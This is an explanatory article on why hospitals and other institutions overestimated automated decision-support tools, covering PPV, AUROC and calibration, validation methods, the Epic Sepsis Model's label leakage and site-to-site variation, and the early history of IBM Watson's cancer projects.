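# How institutions misjudged automated advisers before deploying them

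## What is an automated adviser, and how is one tested?

An automated adviser, also called decision support, is software that gives a person a score, alert, recommendation or draft to use in a decision. Hospitals use it to spot patients who are getting worse, public bodies to sort cases, and firms to set prices. The person makes the final decision, so the benefit depends on both the output and what the person does with it. Since the early 2010s, some institutions have bought automated advisers and found only after deployment that the software did less than they had assumed.

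The advice takes several forms. A risk score is a number, such as a patient's probability of developing sepsis (life-threatening organ failure brought on by infection) in the next few hours. An alert is a message that appears when a score crosses a threshold. A treatment recommendation ranks the options for one patient, as IBM's Watson for Oncology did for people with cancer. A price estimate forecasts what an asset, such as a house, would sell for. A drafted note is a clinical note produced by an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and writes the draft with a large language model (LLM), which generates text from a prompt. Some of this software learned its method from past data and some follows a rule a person wrote, but buyers face much the same questions about both.

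Before signing, a buyer usually sees a demonstration on cases the seller picked, a fact sheet with a few performance figures, and a list of reference customers who already use the product. A vendor claim is a performance figure from the seller that nobody independent has checked. Reference customers can report on installation, support and whether staff like the tool, but they know no more than the buyer about its accuracy unless they have compared its output with what later happened to their own patients.

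In the European Union, a medical product needs clinical evidence to obtain the CE mark, the certificate that allows its sale, but that evidence is not public. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* that published papers are therefore often the only evidence a hospital can get.

### What the figures on a fact sheet mean

In an invented example, a hospital runs a tool on 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have the illness it is meant to detect. The tool's fact sheet gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, so it flags 24 of the 30 ill patients and misses 6. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the tool does not flag, so it correctly passes over 873 of the other 970 patients and wrongly flags 97.

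A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be correct. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, measures this. Here, 24 of the tool's 121 alerts (24 + 97) are correct, so the PPV is about 20%. The same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, could also be used on a ward where only 5 patients in 1,000 are ill.

| | 30 ill in 1,000 | 5 ill in 1,000 |
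|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 24 | 4 |
| Ill patients missed | 6 | 1 |
| False alarms | 97 | about 100 |
| All alerts | 121 | about 104 |
| PPV | about 20% | about 4% |

Nothing about the tool has changed, and staff get nearly as many alerts as before, but 1 in 26 is now correct instead of 1 in 5. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × share ill) ÷ [(sensitivity × share ill) + (1 − specificity) × share not ill]

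When illness is rare, the second term in the brackets is much larger than the first. To return to a PPV of 20% on the second ward, the tool would have to cut its false alarms from about 100 to 16, which requires a specificity of 98.4%. The overall percentage correct is an even worse guide. On the first ward, the tool classifies 897 of 1,000 patients correctly, but software that never raised an alert would classify 970 correctly.

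Whether one correct alert in five is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much a missed case does. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The usual threshold for advanced surgery is a probability of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Statistics cannot determine which threshold to use, and a seller who sets it in advance makes that choice for the buyer.

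Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold. Lowering it catches more of the ill patients but also causes more false alarms. Fact sheets therefore often give the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which covers all thresholds. It is the chance that the tool ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The first ward contains 30 × 970 = 29,100 pairs of one ill patient and one patient who is not ill, and an AUROC of 0.85 means that the ill patient has the higher score in about 24,700 of them.

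The AUROC measures only ranking, so it can be identical on both wards while the PPV falls by a factor of five. Some statisticians therefore call it misleading for rare events. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, because the AUROC is only supposed to measure ranking, but they also hold that no AUROC is high enough to make a tool "useful". They point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though the model would then advise against advanced surgery for a woman at extreme risk.

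Such a division destroys calibration. A tool is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 fall ill. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give an example from a test on 2 million British patients. Two scores for the ten-year risk of heart disease, QRISK2 and a version of the Framingham score, had almost equal AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776, but Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for QRISK2. A buyer who compared only AUROCs would have narrowly preferred Framingham and treated nearly twice as many men. Researchers report calibration far less often than AUROC, and *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in heart surgery, describes the same omission.

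All these figures require a record of who was really ill. This record is the label, the outcome that a tool is trained to predict and is scored against, and a poor label makes every figure computed from it unreliable. Other kinds of advice are measured differently. Treatment recommendations are usually scored by concordance, the share of cases in which the tool's advice agrees with the experts' own decision, but concordance does not show who was right. The error in a price estimate is the difference between the estimate and the price at which the asset sells. For a drafted note, somebody has to compare the text with the consultation and count the omissions and the hallucinations, which are statements that an LLM presents as fact although they are false or absent from the source material.

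### Kinds of test

A sensitivity of 80% means little unless the buyer knows how it was measured and on which patients. A good result can establish much more in some tests than in others.

| Test | What a good result shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The tool can give sensible output on cases that somebody chose | How often it does so on cases that nobody chose |
| Internal validation | It works on data from the source that supplied its development data | Whether it works anywhere else |
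| External validation | It works in at least one other place or period | Whether the buyer's site resembles that one |
| Local validation | It works on the buyer's own cases | If those are past cases, whether it copes with live data |
| Silent trial | It works on the buyer's live cases | What staff do once they see the output |
| Before-and-after study | Decisions or outcomes changed after the tool went live | Whether the tool caused the change |
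| Randomised trial | The tool caused the change | Whether the effect carries over to other sites and later versions |

A demonstration would be weak evidence even if the seller drew the cases at random. A tool that fails on one case in ten handles ten random cases without failing about 35% of the time.

Internal validation is a test by the developer on data from the same source as the data used to build the tool. In its crudest form, the developer scores the tool on the same cases used to build it. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) fitted a model to the records of 20,207 patients from a trauma trial and found an AUROC of 0.815. When they fitted it to small samples of those records and scored it on the same samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. Developers commonly set aside a random portion of the data for testing instead,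 but that portion still comes from the same hospitals and years, and a developer who dislikes the result can split the data again. For better internal validation, Collins and colleagues recommend resampling methods that estimate how much the score is inflated and subtract that amount. They also allow that a tool developed on large and representative data may not need an external test straight away.

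External validation tests a tool on data from a place or period that played no part in building it, and performance there varies widely. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies of sepsis models and found an average AUROC of 0.913. The expected range for a comparable model in a new setting was 0.660 to 0.983, or from mediocre to nearly perfect. Even this range may be too optimistic, because most of the 34 studies were internal validations.

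Who runs the external test also matters. In an independent validation, people with no stake in the sale design and run the test. Collins and colleagues suspect that external validations are generally published only when the results are favourable. They also call the word "validated" arguably misleading, because it means only that a model was tested, whatever the result. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sepsis alert from the records-software company Epic had an AUROC of about 0.63 in independent validation, despite being widely adopted.

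Local validation is a test by the buying institution on its own cases. It lets a hospital estimate what the PPV will be with its own share of ill patients. The test may take more records than buyers expect. One suggested minimum for assessing calibration precisely is 200 patients with the illness and 200 without it. Finding 200 ill patients takes the records of about 6,700 people where 3% of patients are ill, and 40,000 where 0.5% are.

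Past records can still differ from the data a tool receives in daily use. In a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases while the hospital records its output and hides it from staff. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports one in Toronto, of a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and estimates which of them will need surgery. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50 on 523 kidneys seen in the clinic between August and December 2020. It flagged all 523, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

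The team first suspected differences between the patients, because the new ones were younger than those in the original data and had a different mix of left and right kidneys. Adding age and kidney side to the model moved the AUROC to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, so a test on archived JPEGs, however large, would have missed the fault. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs first, the AUROC rose to about 0.85, and a retrained model scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial.

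McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that silent trials also let a hospital choose its threshold and see how the tool fits into daily work. Silent trials remain uncommon, or at least seldom published. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all the trials reported performance figures such as the AUROC, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against the clinical facts on site.

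### Accurate output, better decisions, better outcomes

The tests up to and including the silent trial measure accuracy. Buyers commonly want more, and they don't separate the claim that the output is accurate from the claims that staff decide better with it and that patients or clients end up better off. Accurate output may not improve staff decisions, and better decisions may not improve outcomes for patients or clients.

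Most alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, apply the standard medical definition to a patient's blood results, so their accuracy is hardly in dispute. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Where the alerts were on, staff called in a kidney specialist 45% more often and exposed fewer patients to a class of painkillers that can harm the kidneys. Deaths did not clearly fall. The estimated risk of death was 4% lower with alerts, but the data are compatible with anything from 11% lower to 3% higher. Somewhat fewer patients progressed to a worse stage of injury, and more went on dialysis, which could mean timely or needless treatment. Chen and colleagues rate most of this evidence as low or very low in certainty.

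The same alerts show why it matters how a hospital measures the benefit. A before-and-after study compares results from before and after the tool went live, so it mixes the tool's effect with that of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as staffing, season or a new treatment guideline. The alerts can also distort the comparison by changing which cases are recorded. Chen and colleagues found that alerts led staff to record kidney injury more often. If the extra cases are mild, the death rate among recorded cases falls even though nobody lives longer. A randomised trial avoids both problems by choosing at random which patients, wards or shifts get the tool, and then comparing all of them. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, itself the report of a randomised trial, reviewed earlier work and found that seven of ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts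 reported better results for patients. The three earlier randomised trials were less encouraging, and one of them found more deaths with the alerts in non-teaching hospitals.

Tools that learn from data have a better record in trials than kidney alerts do, but the evidence that they improve patients' health is thin. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials and classed 40 as positive. But it judged each trial mainly by that trial's own main measure, which might be diagnostic accuracy or time saved, and the 15 trials of prediction and decision-support tools gave mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) found nine studies in which clinicians in general adult medicine saw a tool's output while they could still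 act on it. Care processes consistently improved; for instance, patients received antibiotics sooner. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those four were not randomised.

Buyers looking for evidence on decisions or outcomes will often find none. Of the 173 radiology products that Antonissen and colleagues found on sale in Europe in March 2023, 34% had no peer-reviewed evidence and another 35% had evidence only of technical feasibility or accuracy. Fewer than half of the newer papers were independent of the vendor.

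## Why did hundreds of hospitals rely on a weak sepsis alert?

Epic Systems sells the medical-record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it added the Epic Sepsis Model to that software, and hundreds of hospitals turned the model on. Most had little evidence of how well it worked except Epic's own figures until June 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a large test and found that the model performed much worse than Epic had reported.

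Hospitals had good reason to want such an alert. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, early treatment saves lives, and doctors often cannot be sure a patient has it while it is developing. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* notes that federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. In Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the Michigan researchers attribute the spread of such tools to loose federal regulation and to how easily they fit into the record system.

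### What Epic's customers knew

Version 1 of the model is a penalised logistic regression. It gives each item in a patient's record, such as a temperature, a blood result, an old diagnosis or a drug order, a fixed weight. It then adds up the weighted items and turns the total into a probability:

score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are the items in the record and the b's are the weights. "Penalised" means the fitting procedure keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support larger ones, so that the model fits fewer chance patterns in the data. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters (visits or hospital stays) from three health systems, and every customer received the same weights. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic recommended a threshold between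 5 and 8.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to Aquino, Epic also reported a PPV of 16% at a threshold of 4%, and 50% at a threshold of 40%. A buyer could reasonably conclude that the tool ranked patients fairly well and became quite precise at a high threshold.

A customer's test of the model was also available by February 2019, although one of its authors worked for Epic. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) scored the model on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals, which had licensed it in 2017, before its general release. The model's AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the early-warning score the hospitals already used. At a threshold of 5, its sensitivity was 66% and its positive predictive value was 44%.

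That PPV depended heavily on how sepsis cases were counted. Any stay with a billing code for sepsis counted as a case, which put the share of stays with sepsis at 18%. If the share had been 7%, as it later was in Michigan, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of about 20%.

The timing should have worried readers more. The score reached the threshold a median of 7 hours after staff had first drawn blood to measure lactate, a test that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues thought this might be partly because the model did not run in the emergency departments. Even so, a hospital that read the paper in 2019 had reason to ask whether the alert would give its doctors any new information.

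### What the Michigan test found

The Michigan team examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They did not accept a billing code alone as proof of sepsis. A stay counted if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if a sepsis code came with recorded signs of inflammation and organ failure. They found sepsis in 2,552 stays, about 7%, and an AUROC of 0.63. The hospital's alert threshold was 6, which gives these counts:

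| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged. The alert might have sped up treatment for the other 183, or one in every 38 patients flagged. Over the ten and a half months of the study, staff would have had to check about 22 newly flagged patients a day to find about four a week whose antibiotics were late.

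These counts include each stay only once, however often the alert appeared. A doctor told MedCity News (2021) that the warnings came up two or three times a day. One patient set them off because a lung disease made him short of breath and gave him a rapid heart rate. The doctor thought the alerts caused "a lot of moral distress" among nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient. The other common worry is alert fatigue, in which staff who see many false alarms start to ignore them all.

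Michigan is a single large academic hospital. A later study covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to 2022, and the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's performance varied by hospital.

### How the doctors' own suspicion got into the score

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how Epic labelled sepsis cases. Epic counted a hospital stay as a sepsis case if the hospital had billed for sepsis. Hospitals and departments bill differently, and a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised is unlikely to have a sepsis billing code. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that this trained the model to predict the cases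 clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise them, even though clinicians also miss cases.

The inputs made this worse because they included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at 10:00, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The order raises the score at the 10:15 update, which triggers an alert. At 11:00 a blood result confirms that the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. In the data, the alert came 45 minutes before sepsis, even though it came 15 minutes after the doctor had suspected it and ordered treatment.

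Researchers call this label leakage. An antibiotic order predicts a sepsis diagnosis, so a model that uses it scores well on past records, but an alert based on the order comes too late to warn the person who placed it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing mattered. They took 77,582 Michigan stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis, and used each patient's highest score. They then repeated the calculation with fewer and fewer of the scores:

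| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or lactate | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC of 0.87 is less impressive than it looks because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The 0.62 comes from the conventional test and agrees with the 2021 result. Even in that test, the model benefited from staff orders. In 85% of the sepsis stays, staff had placed at least one of the listed orders before the patient met the criteria. Without the benefit of those orders, the model did no better than guessing.

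Leaving antibiotics out of the inputs would probably not have solved the problem. When Kamran and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55. It was 0.49 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test or blood culture. Doctors tend to order tests before treatment, so a test order is an earlier sign that they suspect sepsis.

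Leakage may not explain the whole fall, because sepsis is harder to predict early in a stay, when there is less information. Patients had a median of 22 orders on file when staff first acted, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the comparison model lost 0.09, so more than half of the loss may reflect the difficulty of predicting sepsis that early. The loss still mattered to hospitals that had bought the model for early warning.

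### Epic's reply

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes Epic's response to the 2021 study. Epic called the set-up "hypothetical" and said the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It argued that ward doctors and nurses would want a higher threshold with fewer false alarms, and that every hospital has to tune the threshold to its users. Epic added that in real use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

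Epic is right that the threshold should depend on who gets the alert, but the model's AUROC, which covers all thresholds, was only 0.63. A higher threshold would have cut the 6,128 false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer sepsis patients than the 843 the model did catch, and the model was already missing two in three. The threshold of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended, and Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen it for the alerts that clinicians received.

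The 183 patients are a better argument for the alert. If a nurse can rule out sepsis in two minutes, 38 checks take a little over an hour, which is a short time to spend finding one patient whose antibiotics are late. But this holds only if staff keep checking properly after dozens of false alarms and the alert reaches them early enough to matter.

Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and said that the two sides differed on how to define the onset and timing of sepsis. Epic's figure measures how well the model finds sepsis as hospitals bill for it, with onset dated by the doctor's response. The Michigan figure dates onset by the patient's condition, which is what matters to a hospital that wants to treat people sooner. A customer who saw only "0.76 to 0.83" could not tell which definition Epic had used.

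Epic also said that customers have "complete transparency" into the model. If so, a customer could have found the antibiotic orders among the inputs, but only if someone looked for them and understood the consequence of including them. Outside researchers complained that the model was proprietary and opaque. In a tweet that Healthcare Innovation reproduces, Singh argued that Epic's modelling deserved more scrutiny because the company both develops models and controls the platform that runs other developers' models.

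One study suggests that version 1 saved lives. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) compared one centre before and after it began screening patients with the score, and found that the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. Cull and colleagues call the result "hypothesis generating". Dutta, McMurry and colleagues are more doubtful in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Cull and colleagues identified sepsis by billing codes, and a hospital may code more mild cases as sepsis during a sepsis campaign, which would distort the comparison as it can with kidney alerts.

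### Two emergency departments in Houston

Harris Health, which runs two county hospitals in Houston, turned on version 1 in December 2022, eighteen months after the Michigan results and a month after Epic had released a successor. It set the threshold at 6, as Epic recommended. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) checked all 145,885 adult emergency visits in 2023.

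The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and in 550 of them sepsis followed within six hours. The positive predictive value (PPV) was therefore 7.6%, or about 13 alerts for each such case. Another 3,180 patients had sepsis and no alert, which gives a sensitivity of 14.7% (550 out of 3,730). Even that is a high estimate, because it leaves out 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis, but whose sepsis did not begin within six hours after the alert. Including them lowers the sensitivity to 10%. If an alert at any point in a sepsis patient's visit counts as a success, the sensitivity rises to 41% and the PPV to 31%.

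Among the patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the median lead time was 0 minutes, and half got the alert only after sepsis had begun. Ostermayer and colleagues conclude that the alert added little to what the doctors were already doing.

Their study defined sepsis partly by orders for antibiotics and blood cultures. The alert may have prompted some of those orders, a weakness that affects most tests of a live tool. They suspect that the model did worse because their patients, 59% of them Hispanic and 26% Black, differed from those whose records Epic had used to build it.

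### Version 2

Epic rebuilt the model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which draws on internal company documents, reports that Epic began to recommend training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Version 2 consists of gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

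Its label follows the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, under which a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens by a set amount around the time of a suspected infection. In hospital records, an infection counts as suspected if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. The label therefore still depends on what doctors do, and a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a case.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, including Michigan. Each system had tuned the model to its own patients. For a fair comparison, the researchers looked up the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases at each site:

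| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's reported AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 held up this time. Version 2 did better at every site than version 1, which ran silently on the same patients and had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

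The differences between sites matter as much to a buyer as the improvement. If a hospital like Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Using Michigan's threshold of 14 would give a hospital like Emory more false alarms. The model had its highest AUROC at MetroHealth, but its PPV was lower there than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer among MetroHealth's patients. Wong and colleagues found that the model did worse at the two sites made up only of specialist referral hospitals, where patients have more complex conditions and more of them develop sepsis after admission.

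The 60% figure also excludes some patients. In the first hour, the model is unreliable until a complete blood count is available, so on Epic's advice the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching 42% of all cases. Because version 2 was already live, its alerts may also have led staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a case, which would make the model look more accurate. The researchers think this effect was small because the sepsis rate did not change.

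A silent trial avoids that last problem. Dutta and colleagues ran one at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system around Boston, covering 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. They had trained version 2 on about 250,000 of the system's earlier encounters. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals and 0.85 for the CDC's surveillance definition. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. Because the AUROC varied by as much as 0.09 between definitions, a hospital's AUROC for sepsis is hard to interpret unless the hospital also states which definition it used.

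The overall AUROC of 0.89 also depends on which patients are included. In 68% of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department. Few of these patients had sepsis, and most were easy to tell apart from those who did. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

Dutta and colleagues report that accuracy did not fall when they excluded scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order. For Sepsis-3, that result was almost guaranteed, because they had already dated the onset of sepsis to the first culture or antibiotic. Excluding scores from after the first lactate order is more informative, because that order was often the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis in Kamran's Michigan data. This exclusion lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 in the Michigan data but by at most 0.02 in the four-system study, so it is still unclear how much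 version 2 depends on doctors' suspicion.

### One score per patient, or every score?

All the AUROCs for version 2 so far are patient-level figures. To calculate them, researchers reduce each stay to a single number, usually the highest score, and check whether sepsis patients have higher numbers than other patients. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, nearly 200 over a two-day stay, and staff have to deal with alerts as they come. In a prediction-level test, researchers take each score separately and check whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours.

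A hypothetical patient develops sepsis 30 hours after admission, and their score crosses the alert threshold at hours 3, 21 and 27. A patient-level test covering the last eight hours before sepsis records a success because of the alert at hour 27, and the two earlier alerts don't affect the result. A prediction-level test with an eight-hour horizon counts one correct alert and two false ones.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran both tests on the same 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine's three hospitals near Boston. Version 2 was running silently there, and they used the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

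| | Patient level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per correct alert | 6 | 24 |

They argue that the patient-level figure is biased upwards. For sepsis patients, it uses only the hours just before onset, so it leaves out earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis mostly have short stays, which leave little time for a false alarm. At Tufts, their median stay was under 5 hours, compared with nearly 7 days for patients with sepsis.

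Hospitals often mute the alert for several hours after it goes off, to spare staff repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the prediction-level AUROC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing. For example, the invented patient's false alert at hour 21 would mute alerts until hour 29, so the useful alert at hour 27 would never appear. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, though they found that the PPV remained low. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the model with the mute in place.

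The Tufts gap of 0.24 is unusually large. In the four-system study, the AUROC was only 0.04 to 0.07 lower at prediction level with a 12-hour horizon than at patient level, and it stayed between 0.75 and 0.85. At Mass General Brigham it fell from 0.89 to 0.84. Tufts used the general version of the model, which had not been tuned to its patients. Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning would help, but the untuned model did about as well at patient level as the tuned ones elsewhere, so the lack of tuning probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

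The studies also calculated AUROC differently. Tuttle and colleagues calculated it separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so they compared patients only with others who had been in hospital equally long. The other two studies did not split the scores by hour. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and alerts were also most frequent at the start. Pooling all the scores therefore raises a model's AUROC when it rates new arrivals as riskier than patients on their third day, a distinction nurses could make without software. The Tufts method is a stricter test because it removes that advantage.

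The figure a hospital needs depends on how it uses the alert. In the four-system study, staff would have to check 4 to 8 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis at some point in the stay. That may be acceptable if an alert only puts the patient on a watch list. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours, which is a lot if each alert interrupts a doctor's work. None of the tests of version 2 measured whether using it improved patients' outcomes.

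Many hospitals have not switched to version 2. In May 2025, Epic counted 125 organisations on version 1 and 78 on version 2. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still relying on version 1. The work involved may partly explain the delay, since a hospital has to match the model's inputs to its own records and, if it follows Epic's advice, train the model on its own patients.

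## Why did hospitals buy Watson's cancer advice before it was tested?

Epic's customers misread an accuracy figure, but hospitals that bought cancer advice from IBM's Watson had no such figure, because nobody had measured whether patients did better when their doctors followed the advice. Buyers relied on the reputation of the cancer centre that had trained the software and on studies showing that it often agreed with doctors. Some also misunderstood where the advice came from.

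Watson became famous in 2011 by winning the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM then used the name for two separate cancer projects. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on one, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which never reached patients. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York trained the other, Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals around the world.

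### MD Anderson's $62 million project

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. The software was supposed to analyse the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients, suggest treatments and match patients with clinical trials. By September 2016, when IBM ended its support, the hospital had paid IBM about $39 million and the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers nearly $23 million, according to a University of Texas System audit quoted by Ars Technica. McCallion (2017) notes in *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* that the hospital had neither used the system in clinical care nor piloted it anywhere else.

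The auditors looked mainly at how the hospital had spent the money. The project leader, Lynda Chin, who was married to the hospital's president, had arranged most of the agreements without competitive bidding. Some fees were just below the level that required approval from the university's Board of Regents. The hospital paid invoices whether or not it had received the services, and it spent donations before they arrived, leaving a deficit of $11.59 million. Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017) adds that the payments did not depend on meeting tangible goals, so a failed test would not have stopped them.

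Chin also kept the project out of the hospital's approval process for information technology (IT), on the grounds that it was research. She told the auditors that the IT department's leaders had never asked her to follow their policies, and that she took their silence as consent. Meanwhile, the hospital changed its medical-record software. The project team did not adapt Watson to the new system, so Watson stopped receiving current patient data, a problem the IT department could have foreseen.

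Best Practice AI, quoting Forbes, reports that the project's focus also shifted from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer. Chin later blamed the difficulty of getting software to read doctors' shorthand and the small number of patients at a single centre. She thought even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which subgroups respond to which drugs. The blogger Thomas Dinsmore, a harsh critic of the project, objects in *More Trainwreck Thoughts* that the team knew from the start it had only one centre's data.

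The project's only performance figure shows how a vendor's claim can gain authority. Cancer doctors at the hospital told the auditors that an internal pilot on lung cancer had reached an accuracy "near 90 percent". IBM then cited 90% accuracy as "the state's finding", but the auditors had only recorded what the staff told them, and they warned readers not to take the audit as an opinion on how well the system worked. The audit is therefore not evidence that the technology failed either. IBM maintained that the project was a success and that MD Anderson could probably have deployed it.

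### How Watson for Oncology worked

Watson for Oncology did reach patients. In September 2017, an investigation by the health news site STAT, also published by Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, reported that more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it. Only two were in the United States. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought, and sometimes paid consulting fees.

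At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse typed in the patients' details, which took her about 90 minutes a week, and clicked a button labelled "Ask Watson". The software returned a list of treatments coloured green for recommended, orange for consideration and red for not recommended. It also searched the medical literature and attached relevant papers.

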